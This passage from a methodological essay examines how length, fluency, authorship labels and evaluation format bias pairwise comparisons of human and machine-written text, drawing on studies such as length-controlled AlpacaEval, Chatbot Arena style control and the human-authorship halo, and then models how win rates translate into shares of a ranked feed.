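Removing one difference also makes the others matter more. Zarei and colleagues suggest that the position bias in their length-controlled pairs arose because judges fall back on position when little else separates two texts. Letting judges call the summaries equal and having them assess each criterion before choosing cut the share of pairs in which the verdict depended on order by between 44% and 65%. An experiment that controls length but shows each pair in only one order and forces a choice may therefore replace length bias with position bias.

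A length limit also affects content. A model told to answer a medical question in 50 words has to leave out information, so its answer may be less useful than the one it would normally give. This is a fair test of what the model can do in 50 words, but weaker evidence about the answers people would normally see.

### Trimming

Trimming the longer text to the length of the shorter one guarantees equal length and works on texts that already exist. But it can cut off an argument's conclusion or the last step in a set of instructions, and judges may then reject the text because it is unfinished. If the machine text was the longer one, trimming can bias the comparison against it instead of in its favor.

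Cutting off the end of a text does fairly little damage to a news report, which usually has its most important facts at the top, but it does more to a proof or a short story. Experimenters can instead have a person or a model condense the longer text, which avoids the abrupt ending. But paraphrasing can drop a qualification or make a tentative claim sound certain, and the judges are then comparing different content. If a model condenses the human text, the result also counts as machine-written in the sense used here.

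### Matched pairs

Researchers can also control for length without editing the texts, by counting only the pairs of about equal length. *MeditronFO* (2026), a paper on medical language models, does this as a check on its main comparison, between Gemma-3-27B-MeditronFO and Google's MedGemma-27B. Both models answered 516 questions, and two language models judged the answers. The table gives the MeditronFO model's win rate in per cent.

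| Judge | All pairs | Pairs within 20% in length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-4-31B | 58.8 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52.8 | 48.1 |

The changes are small, so length probably explains little of this result, although the model's slight lead under the second judge became a slight deficit. Matching for length made more difference with another model, EuroLLM-22B. Its MeditronFO version beat the original in 59.0% of all pairs but only 45.5% of those with answers of similar length.

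Matching answers by length works badly when few pairs have similar lengths. For four of the models in *MeditronFO*, only 6 to 50 questions had answers of similar length. With 50 independent pairs, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way, and with six pairs the result is almost meaningless.

Matching on length can also select better human writers, so the remaining pairs may not represent typical human writing. A doctor who writes 200 words to a stranger on Reddit has probably taken more care than one who writes 17. ChatGPT did worse against the longer replies in that experiment, but we can't tell how much of the drop was due to their length and how much to the effort behind them.

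### Deliberately altered versions

Experimenters can also make two versions of the same text that differ mainly in one feature. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) did this for length. In the AlpacaEval test, a version of GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also a version of GPT-4. The baseline's win rate against its own standard answers is 50% by definition. It rose to 64.3% when the researchers told the baseline to answer in as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when they told it to be concise.

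The same model wrote every version, so authorship can't explain the 41-point range. But the detailed answers presumably also contained more useful information. To test length alone, an experimenter would have to add words without adding information, and that padding would itself make the writing worse. The same model should also write both versions, unlike in the retriever tests where Huang and colleagues lengthened the machine passages.

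Fluency is harder to alter than length because it has no obvious unit, and perplexity measures it only roughly. An experimenter can add typos or awkward sentences to a machine text and count how many votes it loses. This measures the effect of mistakes, but not the effect of a plain or unusual style. The experimenter can instead polish the human text, but if a language model does the polishing, the comparison no longer includes purely human writing. A human editor avoids this problem but costs more and may still change the meaning.

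### Adjusting the votes by regression

Regression leaves the texts unchanged and estimates how the votes would have gone if they had been equally long. Dubois and colleagues model the probability that a model's answer beats the baseline's as

P(win) = logistic(M + φ × tanh(d / s) + I).

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. The term M is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. The term I adjusts for the difficulty of each instruction, since the baseline might be better at coding than at other tasks. In the middle term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the strength of the length effect, estimated separately for each model. The tanh function levels off, so beyond a certain point extra length makes little further difference.

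After fitting the formula to the judge's choices, the researchers set the length term to zero and average over the instructions:

length-controlled win rate = average of logistic(M + I).

Controlling for length changed many models' rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as the baseline's, gained 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral whose answers were longer than the baseline's fell eight places as its win rate dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%.

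Adjustment also made the test harder to manipulate. In the most favourable example, the baseline model, the gap in win rate between the concise and detailed versions shrank from 41 points to about 10. For the June 2023 GPT-4, the gap fell only from 13.8 points to 12.2, although win rates were higher after adjustment, so the gap was smaller relative to them. Some of the remaining gap may reflect a real difference in quality, if concise answers leave out things that users need. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the requested length could still move one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%.

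As further evidence for the method, Dubois and colleagues report that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The correlation between the rankings rose from 0.94 to 0.98, an increase just short of statistical significance. But Chatbot Arena voters may favour long answers too, so closer agreement with them doesn't show that the adjustment removed the right amount of length bias.

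LMSYS, the research group that started Chatbot Arena, soon adjusted those human votes as well. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds four features to the Bradley–Terry model: the length of the answer and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. The formula is

P(A beats B) = logistic(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄).

Here β is the logarithm of a model's Bradley–Terry score, so if every z is zero, the formula reduces to the familiar a / (a + b). Each z compares the two answers on one feature, and each γ measures how much that feature influences votes. For length, z starts from

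(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B),

which LMSYS then rescales. Dividing by the sum makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by a third on this measure, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 2%, although the gap is 20 tokens both times.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If the rescaling gives each feature a standard deviation of one, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an otherwise equal rival would win about 56% of the time. The coefficient for lists rose to 0.111 when LMSYS left length out of the model. Long answers tend to have more lists, so the votes give only a rough estimate of how much of the preference is due to each.

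The next table shows some of the larger changes in rank, along with changes from a similar adjustment Scale AI made for length, formatting and loading time.

| Ranking | Model | Rank before | Rank after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Grok-2-mini | 6 | 18 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 11 |
| Chatbot Arena, 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 4 |
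| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 8 |
| SEAL Showdown, 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | 6 | 3 |

Chatbot Arena has since become a company, now called Arena, which still uses this method. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control, and LMArena's *Arena-Rank* makes the code public. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in May 2026 it began correcting for two more biases in votes that users cast partway through a chat. These are a preference for the answer on the left and an advantage for models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier part of the conversation.

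In August 2025, Arena returned to the unadjusted model as its default for search because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. Search is the closest of these settings to information filtering, so coefficients from chat votes are probably a poor guide to how much length or formatting matters in search results.

### What regression assumes

A regression on votes can't separate length from anything that tends to come with it. LMSYS gives the example of a model that reasons step by step, which may make its answers both longer and more often correct. The adjustment would then count some of the benefit of correctness as a preference for length and lower the model's score. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a related problem in models trained to predict human preferences. Two methods of reducing their reliance on length also made them less accurate overall, and more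 than doubled their failures on prompts where people prefer the longer response.

In Scale AI's data, users tended to prefer answers that took longer to load. The company suggests that users associated the wait with more careful thinking, but acknowledges that some unmeasured difference between the answers could be responsible. If slower models are better in ways the regression doesn't measure, adjusting for loading time underrates them.

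Length is also harder to control for in comparisons of human and machine writing than on leaderboards. Leaderboards contain many pairs of similar length because models that write long answers are compared with each other. If nearly every machine text in an experiment is longer than the human one, there are hardly any such pairs. The regression then has to extrapolate, and its estimate depends on the formula chosen.

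Suppose the human texts are all 100 words long. The machine texts win 70% of the time when they have 200 words and 80% when they have 400. What would the win rate be at equal length? Three ways of measuring the difference in length fit both results exactly:

| Measure of length difference | Estimated win rate at equal length |
| --- | --- |
| number of extra words | 64% |
| number of doublings | 58% |
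| difference divided by sum | 54% |

Scale AI uses a version of the first measure and LMSYS a version of the third, while *MeditronFO* uses a logarithmic ratio, which is equivalent to the second. We can't tell from the data which measure is right, because no machine text was close to 100 words long. The usual margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty, since it is calculated as if the chosen formula were correct.

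Dubois and colleagues show that this kind of length control can be exploited. They cut nearly all of a model's answers to a few characters, leaving only answers that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the many losses to shortness and estimated that the model would do well at equal length, which raised its win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. When the researchers limited how much the length term could explain, the figure fell to 12.2%, still more than three times the original. Under a simpler method, which averages the win rates for longer and shorter answers, the same manipulation raised the win rate by 40.8 points.

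The same thing can happen by accident in comparisons of human and machine writing. If the few machine texts that are about as long as the human ones are unusually good or bad, they have a large influence on the estimate.

### Which figure is wanted

Suppose that a machine text is longer than the human text in 80% of pairs. It wins 77.5% of the time when it is longer and 40% of the time when it is shorter, so its overall win rate is

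0.8 × 77.5% + 0.2 × 40% = 70%.

To balance the two cases, we give each half the weight:

0.5 × 77.5% + 0.5 × 40% = 58.75%,

or about 59%. A little over half of the machine text's lead over an even split therefore came from being longer more often.

The balanced rate is less certain than the overall rate because, with 200 independent pairs, the machine text would be shorter in only 40. The 95% interval would run from about 64% to 76% for the overall rate, and from just over 50% to 67% for the balanced rate. The balanced rate of 59% is what the win rate would be if each side were longer half the time and nothing else changed. This is not quite the win rate at equal length, since none of the pairs need contain texts of equal length.

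Length is a confound if we want to measure the effect of authorship alone, so 59% is a better estimate than 70%. It could still be too high or too low, because the pairs with a shorter machine text may differ in other ways. For example, the human writers in those pairs may have known more about the subject.

If we want to forecast what readers will choose in a feed, length is part of the effect as long as machine texts are longer there too. Statisticians call this the total effect, which is the whole difference made by replacing a human text with a machine text, including any difference due to length. Dubois and colleagues instead estimate the effect with length held fixed, which leaves that part out. They state that this assumes one wants to compare models as if their answers were equally long.

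The total effect belongs to a particular mix of texts, and the mix in the feed may not be the same as in the experiment. If the two win rates in the example stay the same,

overall win rate = 40% + 37.5% × (share of pairs in which the machine text is longer).

The win rate rises to about 76% if machine texts are longer in 95% of pairs, but falls to 47.5% if they are longer in only 20%, which reverses the preference. Such a reversal could easily happen on some platforms. The Llama 2 rewrites in the retriever tests were mostly shorter than the human originals, and a strict character limit would leave little room for either side to be longer. Using an experiment to forecast preferences on a platform therefore requires finding out how long the texts there are and reweighting the results to match.

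The effect at a fixed length is also complicated, because it may depend on which length the researchers choose. ChatGPT might have a large advantage over doctors at 200 words, where it has room to be thorough and reassuring, and none at 50. A single "length-controlled" figure would not show that difference.

Similarly, a forecast should include the effect of fluency if machine-written posts are smoother than human ones, but a test of the effect of authorship itself should hold fluency fixed as far as possible. Someone concerned about misinformation may also want to measure the effect of fluency with accuracy held fixed, because Wu and Aji's raters forgave factual errors more readily than bad grammar.

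The fluency gap may not last, either, because human writers can hire editors or learn to use clearer headings. Many can also ask a language model to polish a draft, although the result would then count as machine-written.

### What a report should disclose

Average lengths are not enough to judge a control, since two sets of texts can have the same average and still differ widely within pairs. A useful report would give:

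- the distribution of lengths for the human and the machine texts, and the share of pairs in which the machine text is longer;
- the win rate before and after adjustment, and separately for pairs in which the machine text is longer, shorter or about the same length, with the number of pairs in each group;
- the exact instruction about length, who received it, and how many texts complied;
- for trimmed, lengthened, roughened or polished texts, several examples of both versions, who or what made the changes, and a check by people that the meaning survived;
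- for regression, the formula, the measure of length and the coefficients, along with results under at least one other reasonable measure;
- whether judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie, particularly after a control that leaves the texts very similar;
- whether the headline figure is a total effect or an effect with some feature held fixed, and at what value.

Releasing the raw votes and texts, where copyright and privacy allow, is even more useful because readers interested in another platform can then work out the win rate for the text lengths found there.

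## Labels, sources and surrounding items: what an isolated pair leaves out

Readers can respond differently to two texts of the same length and polish in a feed, where each appears with an author's name, perhaps an AI label, and other items above and below it. People and language models often rate a text lower when they believe a machine wrote it, even if they would have chosen it without knowing. The result also depends on whether a judge sees the two texts together or one at a time, and on whether the competing text is complete.

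### True and swapped labels

*The human-authorship halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2025) separated the effect of a label from the effect of the text. The study used 30 passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one incident on a bus in 99 styles. GPT-4 wrote its own version of each passage from a plain account of the incident and a short instruction about style. 556 people and 13 language models chose which version better matched the style. Some judgements came without labels, some with true labels and some with the labels swapped. The table shows the percentage of judgements in favour of GPT-4's version.

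| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 55.3 | 47.8 | 61.5 |
| Language models | 49.4 | 29.8 | 64.1 |

Haverals and Martin define the bias as the rate under swapped labels minus the rate under true labels. The bias was 13.7 percentage points for people and 34.3 for the models, 2.5 times as large. Each of the 13 models had a larger bias than the people.

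These figures also show how machine text can win blind comparisons even though judges dislike the AI label. GPT-4's version carried the AI label in one condition and the human label in the other, so averaging the two roughly cancels the label's effect. People chose GPT-4's version 54.7% of the time on average, almost the same as the 55.3% without labels. The text gave GPT-4 a small lead, and the label moved the result about seven points in either direction for people and about 17 for the models.

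The labels named Queneau and GPT-4, so some of the bias could come from Queneau's reputation. Haverals and Martin retested the models with the plain labels "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with one version credited to "an award-winning AI" and the other to "a human". The bias was about as large in both retests as in the original test. They report these checks only for models, so Queneau's reputation may still explain part of the effect on people.

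One exercise required the text to avoid the letter "e", a rule that judges could check. GPT-4's version broke the rule nine times. The models chose that version in 29% of trials when it was correctly labelled and in 64% when it was labelled as human. People chose it less often under the human label, in 18% of trials compared with 39% under the correct one. Each percentage is based on fewer than 40 choices, but people may rely less on a label when they can check the text against a clear rule.

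In a second experiment, 14 models judged versions that all 14 had written. When a model saw the same two texts with true labels and with swapped labels, it changed its choice in 32.5% of 5,846 cases. Its stated reasons often changed too. Models praised Queneau's invented science fiction vocabulary under the true label and called it excessive under the AI label. The models gave these explanations after choosing, so the explanations may not reveal what caused the choices.

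### Sources in an AI assistant's answer

An AI assistant that answers from search results must also choose which documents to cite. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) gave three models a question and a set of retrieved documents, only one of which contained the answer. They labelled each document as written by a human or by a language model, and some of the labels were false.

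In the clearest test, people had written all the documents and only the labels changed. On average, 57.4% of Llama 3's citations were correct when the relevant document was labelled as human-written and the others as machine-written, compared with 45.7% when the labels were reversed. For GPT-4, the figures were 69.1% and 65.8%. The models favoured the human label just as consistently when all the documents were machine-written.

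Abolghasemi and colleagues suggest that a bias towards content labelled as human-written could be a "competing hypothesis" for earlier findings that models prefer machine-written content. This bias can't explain those findings directly, because it would tend to produce the opposite result and the models in blind comparisons saw no labels. A model can prefer machine-written prose while also preferring text labelled as human-written.

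### How much disclosure costs

Raj, Berg and Seamans (2026) ran the largest set of disclosure experiments, reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*. In 16 experiments with 27,491 participants, they told some readers that a piece of creative writing was written by an AI model and others that it was written by a person. The AI label lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, Berg's business school.

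Most of the texts were machine-written, so readers might have been reacting to real flaws that they noticed because of the label. To test this, Raj and colleagues used five short stories that had won a writing competition. Telling readers that an AI model had written a story lowered its rating for appeal by 0.393 points, and telling them that a person had written it with AI lowered it by 0.390. Disclosing some help from AI may therefore lower a story's rating about as much as disclosing that AI did all the work.

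In a smaller experiment, *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people a short story by Claude and found no reliable effect of the label. The average rating was 4.72 out of 7 with a human label and 4.52 with an AI label. This drop of about 4% is not far from the 6.2% in the larger study, but the sample was too small to detect a difference of that size. The story scored lowest, at 4.37, with no author line, which wouldn't be expected if readers simply disliked AI.

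A label also has no effect unless readers notice it. Todasco and Cesare excluded 43 of their 300 participants because they couldn't correctly recall the author information, although it appeared directly above the story. People scrolling quickly through a feed would probably miss more labels.

Readers can rate machine text above professional writing even when they are told who wrote each text. Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, had ten professional content creators and GPT-4 write product advertisements and campaign messages of under 100 words. Raters who knew nothing about authorship gave GPT-4's texts an average satisfaction score of 5.29 out of 7, compared with 4.93 for the professionals' texts. Telling raters that a professional had written a text raised its score by 0.09 points, about a quarter of the gap, while telling them that GPT-4 had written a text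 made no significant difference.

The penalty also depends on the kind of text and what researchers measure. In *CHIWORK 2025 Workshop on Generative AI Disclosure, Ownership, and Accountability* (2025), 1,970 people read the same news article and rated it lower when it disclosed the use of AI. But in *Man vs. machine*, an eleven-country experiment on research blogs, readers did not distrust AI-generated text when they knew its source. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* reports that policy messages were about equally persuasive whether the label named an expert AI model or a human expert.

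Engagement is the most relevant measure for feeds. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a review of research on AI labels in social media, cites work in which labels that only stated AI origin had little effect on people's intention to engage with posts. X ranks posts by predicted engagement, so a label could lower readers' opinion of a post without much affecting its rank. However, the cited work measured stated intentions, and people may act differently in a real feed.

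Many machine-written posts have no label, and readers may not suspect that a machine wrote them. In experiments with more than 1,300 people, described by the University of Michigan, most participants who weren't told who wrote a personal message didn't consider that it might be AI-generated. Participants who knew the message was AI-generated rated the sender lower. Blind comparisons are therefore a reasonable model of unlabelled posts that readers don't suspect, but a poor model of posts with a visible label.

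### Seeing two texts or one

In a pairwise comparison, each text also serves as a standard for the other. The psychologist Christopher Hsee showed that removing this standard can reverse a preference. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 112 students what salary they would offer a computer programmer. One candidate had written more programs in the required language, and the other had a higher grade point average, on a five-point scale. Some students saw both candidates and others saw only one. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average offers:

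| Candidate | Both seen together | Seen alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 programs, grade average 3.0 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| 10 programs, grade average 4.9 | $31,200 | $32,700 |

The students knew what a good grade was but had little idea how many programs made someone experienced, so when they saw one candidate, they relied mainly on the grade. When they saw both, they could tell that 70 programs was a lot compared with 10, and experience counted for more. Hsee calls an attribute "evaluable" if people can tell how good a value is without comparing it with another. He hypothesizes that attributes that are hard to evaluate alone matter more when people judge options together than when they judge them separately.

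People can also judge an item against a standard they learned elsewhere. Hsee and colleagues give the example of two business school applicants with test scores of 610 and 590. If evaluators each see only one applicant and know only that higher is better, they will rate the two about equally. If they also know that the average is 600, they will tend to see 610 as good and 590 as poor. If the average is 500, both scores look good.

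The same argument should apply to written answers. Completeness is probably hard to judge from one text, because readers of a short medical reply may not know which warnings it left out until they see a long reply from ChatGPT beside it. Typos and clumsy sentences are easy to notice without a second text. A pairwise test may therefore overstate how much people value thoroughness when they read only one text, and understate how much they value smooth prose. Language models' answers are often both thorough and smooth, so it isn't clear whether they would do better or worse when people see one text at a time.

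Machine text can keep its lead even when raters don't compare it directly with human text. Each of Zhang and Gosline's raters saw texts from only one kind of author, and those who saw GPT-4's were more satisfied than those who saw professionals'. The gap was a modest 0.36 points, and the published test statistic implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4. If ratings roughly followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a GPT-4 text would be higher than one of a professional's text about 57% of the time. Some people rate more generously than others, which pulls this figure towards 50%, so it isn't directly comparable with a win rate from people who saw both texts.

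### Model judges and single scores

Language models also judge differently when they score one text at a time than when they compare two. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two answers a model preferred, then rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering and asked again. Averaged over four models, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the model compared the two answers, and in 9% when it scored each answer separately.

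In another test, the judges assessed only whether answers followed formatting instructions, and both answers in each pair followed all of them by design, so neither was better. The judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of direct comparisons, although the prompt allowed ties, but gave both answers the same score in 85% to 93% of cases when they scored them separately.

A judge that gave almost every answer the same score, however, would produce many ties and rarely change its verdict while missing real differences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) mentions that answers designed to fool a judge also succeed more easily when each is scored alone. But it cites evidence that both people and models pay more attention to length and tone in pairwise comparisons. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) also found that direct comparison strengthened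 model judges' preference for long answers and an authoritative tone.

A win rate can be high even when the judge sees little difference between the texts. A judge that always found the machine text slightly better would choose it 100% of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two OpenAI models gave competing answers average scores that differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points out of 10. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the models still picked winners when they had to compare the answers, and often changed their verdict when the comparison was repeated. The 89% preference for machine-written product descriptions in Laurito and colleagues' experiment doesn't measure how much better the selectors thought those descriptions were.

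### Which kind of judgement a feed requires

A scrolling feed is closer to separate judgement. The next post is usually about something else, and the user decides whether to like it or move on, not which of two versions is better. But Hsee and colleagues treat joint and separate judgement as two ends of a continuum, and note that someone who sees options one after another may remember an earlier one and compare them. Regular users of a feed also know roughly what an average post is like, much as an admissions officer knows the average test score.

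A page of search results is closer to joint judgement, though users mostly compare titles and short extracts rather than whole texts. It also offers more than two options, and in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017), adding a third option changed the pattern of reversals. A result from paired comparisons may therefore not hold for a page of ten links.

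The ranker behind a feed may rank posts differently than its users would. Since X sorts posts by score, a small difference in score can change the order of posts that are otherwise close. An assistant that reads several retrieved passages before it answers can compare them directly, so pairwise tests of language models are probably more relevant to assistants than to feeds.

### Whole passages against fragments

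The passages an assistant compares may differ in ways that have little to do with authorship. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024), the study that Żatuchin reanalysed, Tan and colleagues paired each generated passage with one retrieved from Wikipedia that supported a different answer. Only one of the two answers was right. The researchers matched the average lengths to within 3% and randomised the order.

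On questions from one collection, GPT-4 answered 91% correctly when the generated passage was right, but only 18% when the retrieved passage was right. It had answered every question in the second group correctly when it saw the retrieved passage alone.

The generated passage was right in 59% of GPT-4's conflicts on that collection, so some preference for it was reasonable. But GPT-4 did little better than if it had always trusted the generated passage. Combining the two results gives GPT-4 an overall accuracy of just over 61%.

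The models might have favoured passages that agreed with the answers they would have given anyway. To check, the researchers kept only questions on which a model's unaided answer differed from the answers in both passages. GPT-3.5 still followed its own generated passage in 68% of these cases and the retrieved one in 13%. It also still favoured its own passages slightly more than it favoured Llama 2's, which makes agreement on facts a less likely explanation for the own-text effect that Żatuchin calculated from this experiment. However, the two comparisons used different questions, so the small gap is only weak evidence of self-preference.

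Similarity to the question seems to matter more. On a scale from 0 to 1, word overlap with the question in one collection averaged 0.37 for generated passages and 0.18 for retrieved ones. The preference for generated passages was generally stronger where this gap was larger. Tan and colleagues couldn't vary similarity independently, so the pattern doesn't prove that similarity caused the preference. A passage that a person wrote to answer the question directly might have the same advantage.

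The retrieved passages were also fragments, whereas the generated passages were complete. Search systems often cut long articles into pieces of about 100 words, which can begin or end in mid-sentence. The researchers had the models write longer passages and cut those to the same length, keeping similarity to the question about equal. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the generated passage, out of those that matched either passage, calculated from the published scores. In every case here, the retrieved passage was the correct one.

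| Model and question collection | Complete generated passage | Cut at the end of a sentence | Cut at any point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | 88 | 74 | 74 |
| Llama 2 13B, Natural Questions | 80 | 63 | 61 |
| GPT-3.5, TriviaQA | 82 | 79 | 78 |
| Llama 2 13B, TriviaQA | 81 | 64 | 64 |

Cutting the passages removed nearly two thirds of Llama 2's preference on Natural Questions, measured from an even split, but only about a tenth of GPT-3.5's on TriviaQA. The results barely changed when the cut came at the end of a sentence, which suggests that broken sentences had little effect and that the loss of complete meaning mattered more.

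Unlike Tan and colleagues, Abolghasemi and colleagues made their machine documents by rewriting the retrieved ones, so both versions started from the same fragment. Without labels, none of the three models cited the relevant Natural Questions document more often when it was machine-written. Llama 3, for example, cited it in 69.2% of cases when it was a rewrite and in 71.0% when it was the human original. The task also differed, because the other documents were irrelevant rather than contradictory, but the result fits the idea that much of the preference in Tan and colleagues' experiment came from comparing a purpose-written answer with a piece of a longer article.

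### Neighbouring items

Labels can also affect the items around them. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier research in which putting warnings on only some items made the unlabelled ones more credible. If AI labels work the same way, a platform that labels only half of its machine-written posts could make the other half more believable.

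The same paper describes an experiment with Airbnb host profiles, all written by people. Telling participants that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. A labelled pair is always such a mixture, so tests using labelled pairs may overestimate the penalty in a feed where nearly everything has the same label. Zhang and Gosline's result is consistent with this, since their raters saw only one kind of author and didn't penalise GPT-4. But Raj and colleagues found a penalty even though each participant read a single text, so a visible mixture can't be the only cause.

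### Repeated exposure

Regular users of a feed might learn to recognise machine-written posts, or they might tire of posts that resemble each other. There is little direct evidence on either. To learn to spot machine text, people usually need to find out whether their guesses were right, and feeds rarely show them. *Learning to detect AI texts and learning the limits* argues that most people have probably never rigorously tested this ability, so they may not know how poor it is or see any need to improve.

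If readers learned to recognise machine writing, recognising it might affect their choices as a label does. In Haverals and Martin's experiment, true labels reduced the machine text's share of choices from 55% to 48%. A small preference for unlabelled machine text could therefore disappear as readers get better at recognising it, even if the writing stays the same.

Sameness could have a similar effect. When Zhang and Gosline gave ChatGPT the same prompt several times, the wording changed but the structure and overall arguments stayed "quite similar". Readers may prefer one such advertisement to a professional's but be less impressed by the tenth. Formulaic human posts can become tiresome too, so the question is whether readers tire of machine text faster.

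A trial with one machine text can't measure how repeated exposure changes readers' preferences, because the reader has no earlier machine texts to compare it with. Recruiting more people only gives a more precise average of first impressions. Researchers would need to follow the same readers for weeks, vary how much of their feed is machine-written, and tell some of them which posts are machine-written. Zhang and Gosline's existing data could give a first hint. Each rater judged ten texts from the same kind of author, so comparing early and late ratings could show whether GPT-4's lead shrank. But the median session lasted only about ten minutes, too short to show the effect of months of similar posts.

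## From a pairwise win rate to a share of a feed

A win rate describes an average pair, but a feed shows only the items near the top of its ranking. Two kinds of machine text can win equally often against human text and still get very different shares of exposure, depending on how much quality varies within each kind and how many items of each kind compete. Researchers who simulate search engines and recommenders have to assume much of this, and their most alarming results depend heavily on those assumptions.

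### Equal win rates, unequal shares

Suppose a ranker scores every item, and the scores of human items follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In case A, machine scores have a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so machine items score slightly higher on average but vary half as much. In case B, machine scores have a mean of 0.38 and a standard deviation of 1, so they vary as much as human scores.

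The difference between a random machine score and a random human score also follows a bell curve, which gives

win rate = Φ(m / √(1 + σ²)),

where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the machine scores and Φ(x) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The value in brackets is 0.30 / 1.118 = 0.268 in case A and 0.38 / 1.414 = 0.269 in case B. Both give a win rate of about 61%, so the win rate alone can't distinguish the two cases.

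Now suppose that the feed shows only items that score above 2. About 2.28% of human items pass. In case A, the cutoff is (2 − 0.30) / 0.5 = 3.4 standard deviations above the machine average, and only 0.034% of machine items pass. In case B, it is 1.62 standard deviations above the average, and 5.26% pass. If there are as many machine items as human ones, the machine shares of the feed are

case A: 0.034 / (0.034 + 2.28) = 1.5%

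case B: 5.26 / (5.26 + 2.28) = 70%.

The gap depends on how selective the feed is. The next table gives the machine share, in per cent, at four cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Human items that pass | Machine share, case A | Machine share, case B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50 | 59 | 56 |
| 1 | 16 | 34 | 63 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 1.5 | 70 |
| 3 | 0.13 | below 0.01 | 77 |

At the lowest cutoff, machine items do slightly better in case A than in case B. They lose their majority in case A once the cutoff passes 0.6, a score that about 27% of human items exceed. Real feeds are usually much more selective. Someone who reads 30 of the roughly 1,700 candidate posts on X sees less than 2% of them.

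The exact figures shouldn't be taken as forecasts. A share of 1.5% depends on the far end of a bell curve, and extreme scores may be more common in real data than in a bell curve.

### Adding supply

Let s be the fraction of candidates that are machine-written, and let a and h be the acceptance rates, meaning the fractions of machine and human items that the feed shows. Then

exposure share = sa / (sa + (1 − s)h).

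It is often easier to work with the ratio of machine to human items shown, which is

[s / (1 − s)] × (a / h).

If there are ten machine items for every human one, s is 10/11, and the machine share rises from 1.5% to 13% in case A and from 70% to 96% in case B. To take half the places in case A, machine items would have to outnumber human ones by about 68 to 1.

At a cutoff of 2, the actual ratio a/h is 0.015 in case A and 2.3 in case B. Using a 61% win rate to forecast exposure would set a/h to 61/39, or about 1.6, which assumes that all items of the same kind have the same Bradley–Terry score.

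With a fixed cutoff, the feed also grows as supply grows, but users have limited time. If the feed instead keeps the same number of places when machine supply rises tenfold, the cutoff in case A must rise to about 2.04, and the machine share is 11% instead of 13%.

Publishers can get much the same benefit without publishing more items. If they generate ten drafts and publish only the one that would score highest, the acceptance rate in case A rises from 0.034% to about 0.34%, which has the same effect as publishing all ten. This works only if they can predict the ranker's score. A count of published items would not include the other nine drafts.

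The relevant supply is also limited to pages that could answer the search. A million machine-written pages about mortgages don't affect the results of a search for a bus timetable, so a figure for the whole web is a poor value for s.

### Near-duplicates, personal taste and caps

The formula misrepresents supply when machine items are near-duplicates. Ten versions of one article will have similar scores and tend to pass or fail together, so a few topics may fill up with copies while most have none. If the feed shows only one item from each group of ten, it cancels the tenfold increase in supply, and the share in case A falls from 13% back to 1.5%. But duplicates are harder to remove when a language model can easily reword an article.

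Personal taste can raise the machine share of a feed even while it lowers the machine win rate. Suppose that each user's taste adds a random amount to every item's score, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the same fraction of all items passes as with a cutoff of 2 and equal supply. In case A, the win rate falls from 61% to 57%, but the machine share rises from 1.5% to about 31%. Taste spreads out the tightly bunched machine scores, so more machine items score high enough with some user to pass. This assumes that a user's taste varies as much across machine items as across human ones. If machine items all sound alike, someone who dislikes one may dislike most of them.

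A cap on items per source can affect the machine share more than the ranker's preferences do. Suppose ten machine items from one account and ten human items from ten accounts all pass. A limit of two per account cuts the machine share from 50% to 2/12, or 17%. A publisher who spread the same items over five accounts would avoid the cap.

### How widely quality varies

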